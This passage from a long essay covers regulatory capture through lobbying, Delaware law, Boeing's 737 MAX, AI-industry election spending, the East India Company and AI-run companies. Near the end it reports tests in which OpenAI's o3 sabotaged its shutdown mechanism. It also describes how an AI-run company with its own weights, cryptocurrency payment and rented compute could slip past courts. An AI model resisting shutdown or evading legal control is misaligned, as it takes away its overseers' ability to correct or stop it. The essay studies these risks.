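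His fellow economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms from small ones that can't afford to comply. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, were meant to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business.

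### The channels

Much lobbying is doing legislators' work for them. Congressional offices are small, and one aide may cover a dozen subjects, so a lobbyist who brings a clear explanation and a drafted amendment is useful. Companies and other groups report spending more than $4 billion a year on U.S. federal lobbying.

American companies can't give money directly to candidates for federal office. But since *Citizens United* they have been able to fund super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. A super PAC can influence legislators without giving them anything, because legislators may fear it will support their opponents.

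People also move between government and industry. In 2011 Meredith Baker left the Federal Communications Commission for a job at Comcast, a cable company, a few months after voting to let it take over NBC Universal. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24 per cent on average. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection to the senator.

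The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher on the companies they pursued. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were. The same incentive probably doesn't apply to an official who hopes to work for the company under investigation.

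Industries also have influence because they know more than their regulators. The people who design a new aircraft or drug usually understand it better than anyone else, and they can choose what to tell regulators. Boeing's 737 MAX is a clear recent example.

### Delaware changes its law

An American company can also choose which state's law governs the relations between its managers, directors and shareholders, because it may register in any state, wherever it does business. Delaware, with about a million people, is the legal home of around two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Company taxes and fees supply more than a quarter of the state's revenue.

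In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion, after finding that the directors who approved it were too close to him. Musk told other companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas in June. A few others, including Dropbox, left too, and Delaware's politicians began to worry about losing the revenue from company registrations.

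Delaware's legislature changed the state's corporate law in March 2025. Under earlier court decisions, a controlling shareholder who made a deal with the company could avoid close scrutiny by a judge only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved. For most deals, approval by either group is now enough. The statute also says that a shareholder with less than a third of the votes can't count as controlling, and it limits which internal records shareholders can inspect before they sue. Lawyers at a firm that had worked for Elon Musk helped draft the statute. The state's supreme court restored Musk's Tesla pay package in December 2025 and upheld the new statute two months later.

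Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether this competition is harmful. William Cary argued in 1974 that it was a race to the bottom because states attract managers by weakening shareholders' rights. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, which gives managers a reason to choose good law.

The share-price pressure Winter describes may protect investors, but not anyone else, because share prices don't reflect harm to other people unless the company expects to pay for it. However, moving its incorporation to Texas doesn't free Tesla from California's pollution or labour rules, because those apply wherever a company operates. Competition between states for incorporations mainly weakens the rules about who controls a company.

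### What the money buys

In 2004 Congress temporarily let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, identified 93 companies that had lobbied for this tax holiday and used it. It estimated that they had spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or $221 for every dollar spent.

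That figure exaggerates what the lobbying achieved. It would be right only if the companies would otherwise have brought the same money home and paid the full rate, but many had kept profits abroad to avoid doing so. It also counts the whole saving as a result of lobbying, though Congress might have passed the measure anyway. If lobbying raised the chance of passage by a fraction *d*, each dollar spent on it returned an expected 221*d* dollars. An increase of 10 percentage points would give about $22, and the companies would break even with an increase of less than half a point. Even after a steep discount, this campaign was probably very profitable, but an average return for all lobbying would have to include the campaigns that failed.

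Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), looked at policy more broadly, using 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and whether the government made the change within four years.

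When the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups were compared together, those of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on policy. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured. Interest groups also had a substantial effect, and business groups had a larger effect than mass-membership groups.

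Critics think Gilens and Page's result is less alarming than it sounds. *When Do the Rich Win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examined the same questions and found that affluent and middle-income people agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the affluent won 53 per cent of the time. *Reconsidering the Middle* calls this pattern "coincidental representation", where middle-income people often get what they want because richer people want it too. Bashir (2015) questions whether the statistical test could reliably detect middle-income influence, but Gilens and Page dispute his argument.

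These objections mostly concern the gap between middle and affluent voters. They weaken the finding about business groups less, and that finding matters more for capture. The study also covers only questions that pollsters chose to ask. Capture should be easiest on the technical questions that never reach a national survey, so the study could be missing a lot of it.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies give so little if politicians can be bought. Only about 4 per cent of donations by political action committees, the regulated funds through which companies and unions give to candidates, came close to the legal maximum. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how donations affect legislators' votes and found surprisingly weak effects. In three out of four tests, the effect was statistically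 insignificant or in the opposite direction to the one expected. They concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons that other people join a party or a campaign.

Their evidence predates super PACs. Votes are also only the last stage of making a law, and a donation might buy a quiet change to a draft or keep a bill from coming to a vote.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for up to four years. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. One reason is that companies, unions and campaign groups on both sides of an issue often had allies with money. Another is that most proposals failed, whoever was behind them. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects earlier victories by the powerful. An industry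 with favourable rules only has to prevent change, and it may be able to do that cheaply.

This evidence suggests that money is most useful on narrow questions with no organised opponent, as in the tax case, and that its effect is hard to see when several strong groups disagree.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has run an internal unit whose members approve designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining Boeing employees. The unit had about 1,500 members when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised it. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

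The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could tip the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. The original version could move the tail's stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later let MCAS operate at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, although the software relied on a single sensor.

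Boeing wanted airlines to retrain their 737 pilots for the 737 MAX on a computer, without costly sessions in a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. In 2016 its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training agreed, without knowing how powerful the software had become. Pilots therefore flew the MAX without being told that MCAS existed.

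On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots couldn't overcome it, and all 189 people on board died. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

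In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and kept to the terms of the deal. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. In 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

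On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a MAX in mid-air because workers had failed to refit four bolts. The department then found that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly over how the government would choose an outside monitor. In May 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families of those killed in the earlier MAX crashes, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. Many of the families objected. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, concluding that he couldn't make the government prosecute.

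This case only partly fits the strict definition of capture. The crime prosecutors alleged was deception, and a regulator who believes a lie hasn't necessarily been captured. But Boeing and its industry had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law signed 24 days before the first crash. A House of Representatives committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. Those decisions are much closer to what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture.

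The capture was still weak by their definition, because flying under the FAA was far safer than flying with no regulator would have been. Between 2009 and the MAX's grounding, accidents on US airlines killed only one passenger. Even so, weak capture can evidently kill hundreds of people. The capture also hurt Boeing, which had benefited from it. The grounding cost the company roughly $20 billion, most of which a stricter regulator might have saved it.

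### The AI industry's money

AI companies now use the same channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the 2026 quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are modest for companies of this size, which is the same puzzle that Ansolabehere and colleagues raised.

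Election spending was larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the November 2026 midterms. The centre campaigns against this kind of spending. The donations went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

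The biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

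Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the AI industry's groups had failed while those favouring safety rules had won major victories. He expects members of Congress to fear the industry less and thinks a strong AI law is now much more likely, though President Trump would have to sign it.

The election is weaker evidence against the power of money than it looks, partly because Democrats won almost everywhere. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future's side also had less money in these races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. A good part of the larger sum came from people connected to an AI company, so the dispute was partly within the industry.

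Winning elections may not be the main purpose of corporate campaign spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spread money among candidates who are certain to win, which rewards allies and produces an impressive success rate. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the largest of these PACs, won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, and that this fear has diminished.

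The industry did worst where the burdens it imposed were local. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stigler's theory predicts something like this, because the neighbours of a proposed data centre are few, know one another and expect to bear the noise and higher electricity bills themselves. They could also vote on the data centre as a separate question. Stigler thought informed voters would have rejected the oil quotas too if they had voted on them directly.

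Industry influence is harder to see in the drafting of laws. The bill that Bores co-wrote set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation when New York's legislature passed it. Technology companies lobbied against that version. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 only after negotiating changes, which cut the maximum fine to $1 million. But lobbying over the text of a law doesn't always work. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted such a ban.

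Carney (2026) argues in a newspaper column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, that capture is the wrong word when big companies originate the regulations themselves. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers this case if the rules depart from the public interest. But a company could also propose a rule that is good for everyone, so its authorship alone doesn't show capture.

### Whether the public can win control back

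On the pessimistic reading, all this shows that the law fails to contain corporations. On this view, companies have shaped the law until it rarely stops them from doing anything they badly want to do, even though it looks strict. Delaware rewrote its rules after a few companies left and others threatened to. Boeing avoided a conviction after deceiving its regulator about a plane whose crashes killed 346 people.

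Moss and Carpenter take the other view, that capture is partial and reversible. In the conclusion to their book, they call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". Their strongest candidate for real capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes. Stigler complained in 1971 that it hadn't allowed a single new major airline since 1938. In 1978, after Senate hearings and pressure from economists of both parties, Congress voted to phase out the board's powers, and it closed at the end of 1984.

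Boeing lost some influence as well. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the members of Boeing's internal unit and made it illegal to hide safety-critical information from the regulator. After the 2024 accident, the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. But Congress gave way in 2022, waiving a deadline that would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit alerts on two new versions of the MAX.

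The second reading fits the record better. An industry with complete control would not have lost the airline board, the seat belt fight or a Senate vote by 99 to 1. But these reversals had causes outside the law, such as organised opponents, rival companies with money, or a disaster that made the news. They were also slow. Airline passengers overpaid for forty years, and the East India Company kept its allies in Parliament for even longer. The delay was tolerable when the result was expensive tickets. A captured AI regulator might have to be freed from industry control before the first serious accident, and that has rarely happened in other industries.

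### Capture by AI systems

So far, people have done the lobbying for the AI industry. If AI systems had aims of their own, or ran companies, they might find some of this work easier. Lobbying takes skilled labour, which is expensive. If an AI system could do this work for a hundredth of the price, it would become worthwhile to lobby over many small rules that don't merit a company's attention today.

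Regulators would also know less about an advanced AI system than the FAA knew about MCAS. They may have to examine it with AI tools, perhaps ones made by the company they are examining. This would be delegated certification again, but carried out by tools rather than by Boeing engineers who could tell a journalist they were under pressure.

AI systems might also avoid the free-rider problem. In Stigler's theory, small groups are powerful because they can organise, while large ones have the votes but can't get their members to contribute. A million copies of one AI model that shared the same aims would be a very large group with no free riders, a combination no human interest group has ever had.

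Other changes would help the public. The household in the example above ignored the licensing rule partly because studying it took an evening. An AI assistant could watch for such rules and explain them for a few cents, and a consumer group with three employees could answer a technical proposal line by line. A single letter would carry no more weight than before, but organising would be easier. AI systems also leave records of their work that investigators could demand, while a conversation over dinner rarely leaves any.

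Politicians need votes as well as money, and AI systems cannot vote. A company has employees and shareholders who vote and may worry about their jobs or savings. An AI system with no such people behind it would have to persuade or pay voters who are already suspicious. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, and people may have named a reason that fits the party they already preferred. Still, a politician who openly took an AI system's side in 2026 would be taking a risk. Delaware's 2025 statute was a much safer favour because few voters had any reason to read it.

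## The East India Company, a corporation that ruled territory

For about ninety years, the English East India Company held powers that no government would now give to a business. It taxed tens of millions of people in India and fought wars with its own army, while paying dividends to shareholders in London. In 1833, the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay called this arrangement "strange, very strange" (quoted in Stern, 2011, *The Company-State*). He thought a society of traders was about as fit to run an empire as a tailors' guild. Parliament eventually brought the Company under control, but by then millions of people may have died under its rule.

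### From trade to taxes

On the last day of 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Their charter did not mention ruling territory, but it did let them wage war (Dalrymple, 2015). For most of the next 150 years, the company bought spices, textiles and tea through trading posts in Asia.

In 1717 the Mughal emperor, the overlord of much of India, exempted the Company from customs duties. Its employees also used the exemption for their own private trade, which cheated the treasury of Bengal, one of the empire's richest provinces. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes repeated attempts by Bengal's ruler, the nawab, to make the Company keep to the agreement. In 1756 the nawab captured the Company's base at Calcutta. The next year Robert Clive retook the town, defeated the nawab at Plassey with the help of bribery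 and treachery, and replaced him with a more compliant one. In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops beat an Indian force of nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum.

In August 1765 the defeated emperor signed over the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Revenue rose from £606,000 in the year before the takeover to a peak of £2.5 million two years after. The army grew too, though historians give different figures. Robins says it rose from 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805. Dalrymple gives 260,000 for 1803, twice the size of the British army, and the University of Nottingham's *rule and resistance* says nearly 100,000 at the turn of the century. They may be counting different troops, but even the lowest estimate for the years around 1800 is larger than most countries' armies today.

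Historians also disagree about what kind of organisation the Company was. Dalrymple thinks it stopped being a conventional corporation in 1765, and stresses that a "dangerously unregulated" private firm, not the British government, conquered India. *The Company-State* argues that the Company had been a form of government long before 1765. Peers (2012) explains in a review of the book that the Company had already minted coins, executed people on St Helena, and gone to war with Siam and Bengal in the 1680s.

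Dalrymple treats the Company as a business that outgrew the people who were supposed to regulate it, while Stern treats it as a rival government that Parliament spent more than a century absorbing. If Stern is right, the case is less relevant to ordinary companies, but it may still be relevant to AI systems if they ever take over work that only governments do now.

### The Bengal famine

From August 1769 to January 1770 the rains failed in Bengal. Robins thinks the drought need not have killed many people. Mughal rulers had dealt with famines by cutting taxes, banning food exports and handing out free food. The Company kept collecting its land tax, and in February 1771 its officials in Calcutta reported that revenue had risen. Some of its employees bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. One rupee bought about 240 pounds of rice at the start of the famine and about 6 pounds in June 1770.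 The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, roughly half a per cent of a year's revenue.

Nobody kept a proper count of the dead. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal soon afterwards, estimated 10 million, about a third of the population. The historian Rajat Datta estimates 1.2 million, about 4 per cent. In 1770–71 the Company's executives sent more than £1 million home to Britain, and in March 1771 its shareholders voted to raise their dividend to 12.5 per cent.

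### A rescue with conditions

News of the famine caused outrage in London, but Parliament took control only when the Company ran out of money. In 1767, when the Company looked rich, ministers had settled for £400,000 a year from it and a limit on its dividends. They put off deciding who owned Bengal. By 1770–71 the Company was spending 50 per cent more in Bengal than it collected there. A banking crisis in June 1772 made it hard for the Company to borrow or sell its goods. It owed about £1.5 million on bills coming due and nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. The Bank of England would lend only part of what the directors asked for, so they turned to the government.

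In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and a council in charge in Calcutta, with Parliament choosing three of the five members. It also set up a supreme court there, banned officials from taking gifts, and gave ministers access to the letters arriving from India.

The Act worked badly. Hastings became the first governor-general, and Parliament's appointees tried for years to remove him. In 1780 he shot and wounded one of them in a duel. When Parliament voted in 1782 to recall him, the Company's shareholders overruled it by 428 votes to 75.

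By 1783, after another war in southern India, the Company was broke again. The politicians Charles James Fox and Edmund Burke proposed replacing its directors with seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Commons passed their bill, but King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it.

William Pitt, the new prime minister, took a more tactful approach in the India Act of 1784. The directors kept their seats and their power to hand out jobs, but a government Board of Control could give them orders on civil and military matters. Shareholders lost their veto, and the Crown could recall any official. Pitt also helped the Company borrow enough to keep paying its dividend, and shareholders seem to have cared more about that than about who ran Bengal.

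The Company also depended on Britain's armed forces. Peers notes that it had given up some independence well before Plassey in return for the navy's protection at sea. Dalrymple thinks Parliament's support, including ships and soldiers to fight the French, was perhaps the most important reason the Company could conquer India. The Company's army of Indian soldiers was of little use against the British government, which protected the Company's sea route home.

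### Losing trade, then territory

The Company's charter expired periodically, and the Company had to ask Parliament to renew it. At the renewal of 1793, MPs made it carry some goods for private merchants. By 1813 British manufacturers wanted the Indian market for themselves and had sent Parliament many petitions, and the Company had just asked for another £2.5 million loan. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India but let it keep the one on trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly too and made the Company stop trading altogether, though the Company went on governing India on behalf of the British state.

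The shareholders accepted the 1833 terms by 477 votes to 52. In return, Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent for forty years. This came to £630,000 a year on £6 million of stock, paid from Indian taxes.

In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Peasants and rulers whose land the Company had annexed joined them. The Company's forces put down the revolt and killed tens of thousands of suspected rebels. Parliament then transferred the government of India to the Crown, effective November 1858. The Company had almost nothing left to do except pay its dividend, and it ceased to exist on 1 June 1874. Buying out the shareholders added £12 million to India's public debt.

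### The Company's friends in Parliament

All this took so long partly because many of the people regulating the Company supported it. Dalrymple writes that nearly a quarter of MPs held Company stock when they voted that the *diwani* belonged to the Company and not to the Crown. Men who had grown rich in India could also buy their way into Parliament. Thomas Rumbold won the seat of Shaftesbury in 1774 by paying 20 guineas a vote, and later became governor of Madras.

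In 1773 a committee of MPs concluded that Clive had acquired his fortune from Plassey illegally. His allies amended the motion against him until it was harmless, and the House of Commons then praised his services to the country.

Owning shares didn't always make an MP loyal to the Company, though. After the share price fell sharply in 1769, some MPs who had lost money became the Company's angriest critics.

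In January 1831 The Spectator counted 51 people in Parliament, not including directors, who held shares in the Company or had another interest in it. More than half of them sat for boroughs that private patrons controlled. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many such seats, and the election that followed halved the Company's representation. Parliament ended the Company's trading the next summer. MPs had been moving towards free trade for years, so the Company might have lost its last monopoly anyway, but it had fewer supporters in Parliament to bargain for it.

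### Whose law it was

Parliament took away the Company's independence, its trade and finally its territory, and never had to fight the Company's army to do it. Many people conclude from this that law won. The Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money* describes a long-standing view, in the words of the historian Philip Mason, that the "conscious will of England expressed in Parliament" eventually ended the Company's abuses. Dalrymple also writes that the British state "successfully tamed" the Company, although he warns that corporations resist regulation with every resource they have. The conclusion that law won is right as a claim about control, and it should encourage an optimist about AI.

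Others conclude that the law brought the Company under control late, and mainly for the benefit of the people it represented. Opening the India trade in 1813 helped British manufacturers, who also got higher tariffs against their Indian competitors, including a duty on plain Indian cotton cloth that rose to 78 per cent. Within four years Dhaka, a great weaving city, had stopped exporting textiles to Britain, and by 1840 its population had fallen from 150,000 to 20,000. Although the India Act of 1784 had declared conquest in India repugnant to the nation's honour, the share of the subcontinent under British control grew from about 7 per cent to 62 per cent between then and 1856. A government board supervised the Company throughout that period.

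Nobody in Bengal could vote for the Parliament that made these laws. James Mill, the philosopher who became the Company's chief spokesman, told MPs that any form of democracy in India was "utterly out of the question".

British courts sometimes protected outsiders. In 1768 Harry Verelst, the governor of Bengal, had several Armenian merchants jailed for months without charge. Two of them sailed to England to seek redress, and by 1777 Verelst had to pay three of the merchants £9,700 in damages. But the case took eight years, and few people in Bengal could have afforded the voyage.

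The second lesson fits the evidence better. Parliament was fairly good at making the Company obey it, but much worse at protecting the people the Company governed. Famines continued under Crown rule, including one in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence. A government might likewise keep an AI system fully obedient and still use it against people who have no say in that government.

### Whether states are the better comparison

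The Company did its worst damage while it was acting as a government, which suggests an objection to the corporate precedent. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so anyone worried about the most powerful AI should perhaps look at the record of states, which is much bloodier. The Second World War killed at least 70 million people, and the famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions more. Governments also hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and have come close to using such weapons several times. Grace's point that corporations haven't destroyed humanity would be less comforting if made about governments.

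Corporations may also seem harmless only because governments keep them that way. No government would let a company own nuclear weapons, though some companies might well want them. The East India Company, which had an army and millions of subjects, is good evidence for this. It worsened a famine that killed somewhere between 4 per cent and a third of the people of Bengal. Few other companies have ever had the power to cause deaths on that scale.

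A defender of the corporate precedent can reply that the right comparison for AI depends on whether a stronger authority can restrain it. No court or police force can reliably stop a powerful state from going to war, but even at its height the East India Company answered to a government that could refuse it loans, let its charter lapse or withdraw the navy's protection. Today's AI systems are similarly constrained, because companies own them and run them in data centres that governments can seize or shut down. As long as that remains true, corporations are the closer comparison. If an AI system became stronger than every government, states would be the closer one, and the defender could no longer rely on the corporate precedent.

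But the Company's history suggests that a government won't necessarily control a corporation just because it is stronger. Parliament was stronger than the Company in 1767, and it took a share of the Company's money. If Bengal had been as profitable as Clive promised, the Company might not have needed a rescue in 1772, and Parliament might have waited much longer to regulate it.

The record of states isn't all bad, either. Many governments that command large armies still obey their courts and leave office when they lose elections. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. But such governments also depend on their taxpayers and soldiers, much as the Company depended on its Indian troops. More than eighty years of regulation had left the Company in power. A revolt by those troops ended its rule in under eighteen months, although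 the soldiers lost and Britain went on ruling India.

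## Companies run by AI

An AI-run company is any legally registered company in which AI systems make the decisions, whether or not it has human owners. It can own property and sign contracts like any other company. The East India Company needed people who were willing to work for it to collect taxes and win battles, but an AI-run company might need hardly anyone. It may have no employee who could refuse an order and no manager whom a court could send to prison. Legislators wrote company law on the assumption that companies would have people in them, and legal scholars have argued since 2014 about whether the law requires any.

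### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks American law already allows a company with no people in it. His three-step argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules by private agreement.

1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
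3. The member leaves.

The software is still not a legal person and owns nothing, but the company it runs is a legal person, and nobody is left who could overrule the software.

The main obstacle is that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has no members. A model statute that a number of states have followed allows 90 days without one. Bayern replies that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. He also suggests having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer answer that no legislature meant to permit this, and that judges would refuse to read the statutes that way. No court seems to have decided the question. It may not matter much in practice, because the software could operate almost as freely under a nominal member who never looks at the business, though a court could summon that member.

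Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted Bayern's conclusion and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. Registration would give the algorithm an identity, so people could trade with it without knowing what it was. American governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register. LoPucki wanted to stop algorithms from running businesses, but he doubted any one government could, since companies can move their registration easily and states compete for the fees.

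Arbel and colleagues think this last worry is manageable. A company can choose where to register, but it still needs customers and computing power, and a large country can attach conditions to both. It is also unclear how much a criminal AI would gain from a registered company, which comes with an address for legal papers and usually a bank account. Stolen accounts or a hired human front might serve it better.

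Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 went some way towards recognising organisations governed by software when they passed laws for "decentralised autonomous organisations". These organisations run their rules as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Arbel and colleagues cite the laws as evidence that secure software can replace human management in a legal entity. That seems a little generous, because in most of these organisations people still vote on proposals, and the software counts the votes and carries out the result. Many of the voters are also anonymous, which a government would not want in an AI-run company.

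### Where the law still requires a person

Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human beings, so an AI system can't sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to LLCs, which don't need a board, and it doesn't stop a human director from approving whatever an AI system recommends. Shareholders can sue a director who pays no attention, but a sole owner who wants an inattentive director won't sue.

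Finding the owner has also become harder. A 2021 federal law required most small companies to tell the US Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still have to report. State records often don't name the owner either. To form an LLC in Delaware, a founder has to give the company's name, its registered office and an agent who will accept legal papers, and that agent may serve thousands of other companies. Congress passed the reporting law to catch money launderers, but investigators could also have used the reports to find the person behind an AI-run company.

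Legislators can instead require human involvement in a particular decision. Hale (2026) reports in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that California has done this for workers. Under the new law, an employer can't rely on AI alone to discipline or fire someone. This protects people who work for an AI-run company, but not its customers or neighbours.

### What a court could still reach

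The restraints on ordinary companies hit different targets, and some of those targets disappear along with the people.

| Restraint | AI-run company with a known human owner | AI-run company with no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Damages and fines | The company's money, and sometimes the owner's | The company's money, if a court can find it |
| Prison | The owner or a human director, if they knew enough | Nobody, except perhaps the founder |
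| Loss of a licence | Permission to operate | Permission to operate |
| Antitrust break-up | The company's assets and contracts | The company's assets and contracts |
| Dissolution | Registration and title to property | Registration and title to property |
| Refusal or whistleblowing by insiders | The owner and any human staff | Nobody inside |

Money is the most dependable target for penalties, since an AI system with almost any aim can use it. But the deterrence trap still limits what fines can do. Break-ups may also work less well than the table suggests. Standard Oil's 34 successors had separate managers, who could in time become rivals. If copies of one AI model ran all 34, they might keep setting the same prices without communicating.

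The software can outlast the company, so the last thing the law can target is computing power. An AI system can't act without chips and electricity, which today it mostly gets from data centres owned by companies with human staff. A judge could order such a company to cut off a customer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked in much the same way. Such an order would not work against a system that had its own copy of the weights, paid in cryptocurrency and rented machines in several countries. If that system controlled an LLC without members, a court could strike the company off the register but achieve almost nothing else.

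### Which AI did it

A court that has every power in the table must still decide whom to use those powers against. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his internet connection, and he agrees. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which of them made the decision or even how many there were.

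The story contains two problems. The first, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, is connecting each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. The second, "thick" identity, is sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

They think the law needs both, because owners often can't foresee or prevent what their AI agents do. They compare this with a murder by a Walmart employee. Holding Walmart liable may sometimes make sense, but a legal system that could punish Walmart and not the murderer would be absurd.

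A thought experiment about twins, Anna and Betty, shows why it matters where one agent ends and the next begins. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

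AI models may differ in the same way. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" than when they told it to let itself be shut down. Models that resisted did so more often when the researchers told them no other copy existed. So at least some models seem to behave as if it mattered whether other copies existed. But small changes in wording had large effects, which suggests these preferences are not very stable.

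### The A-corp

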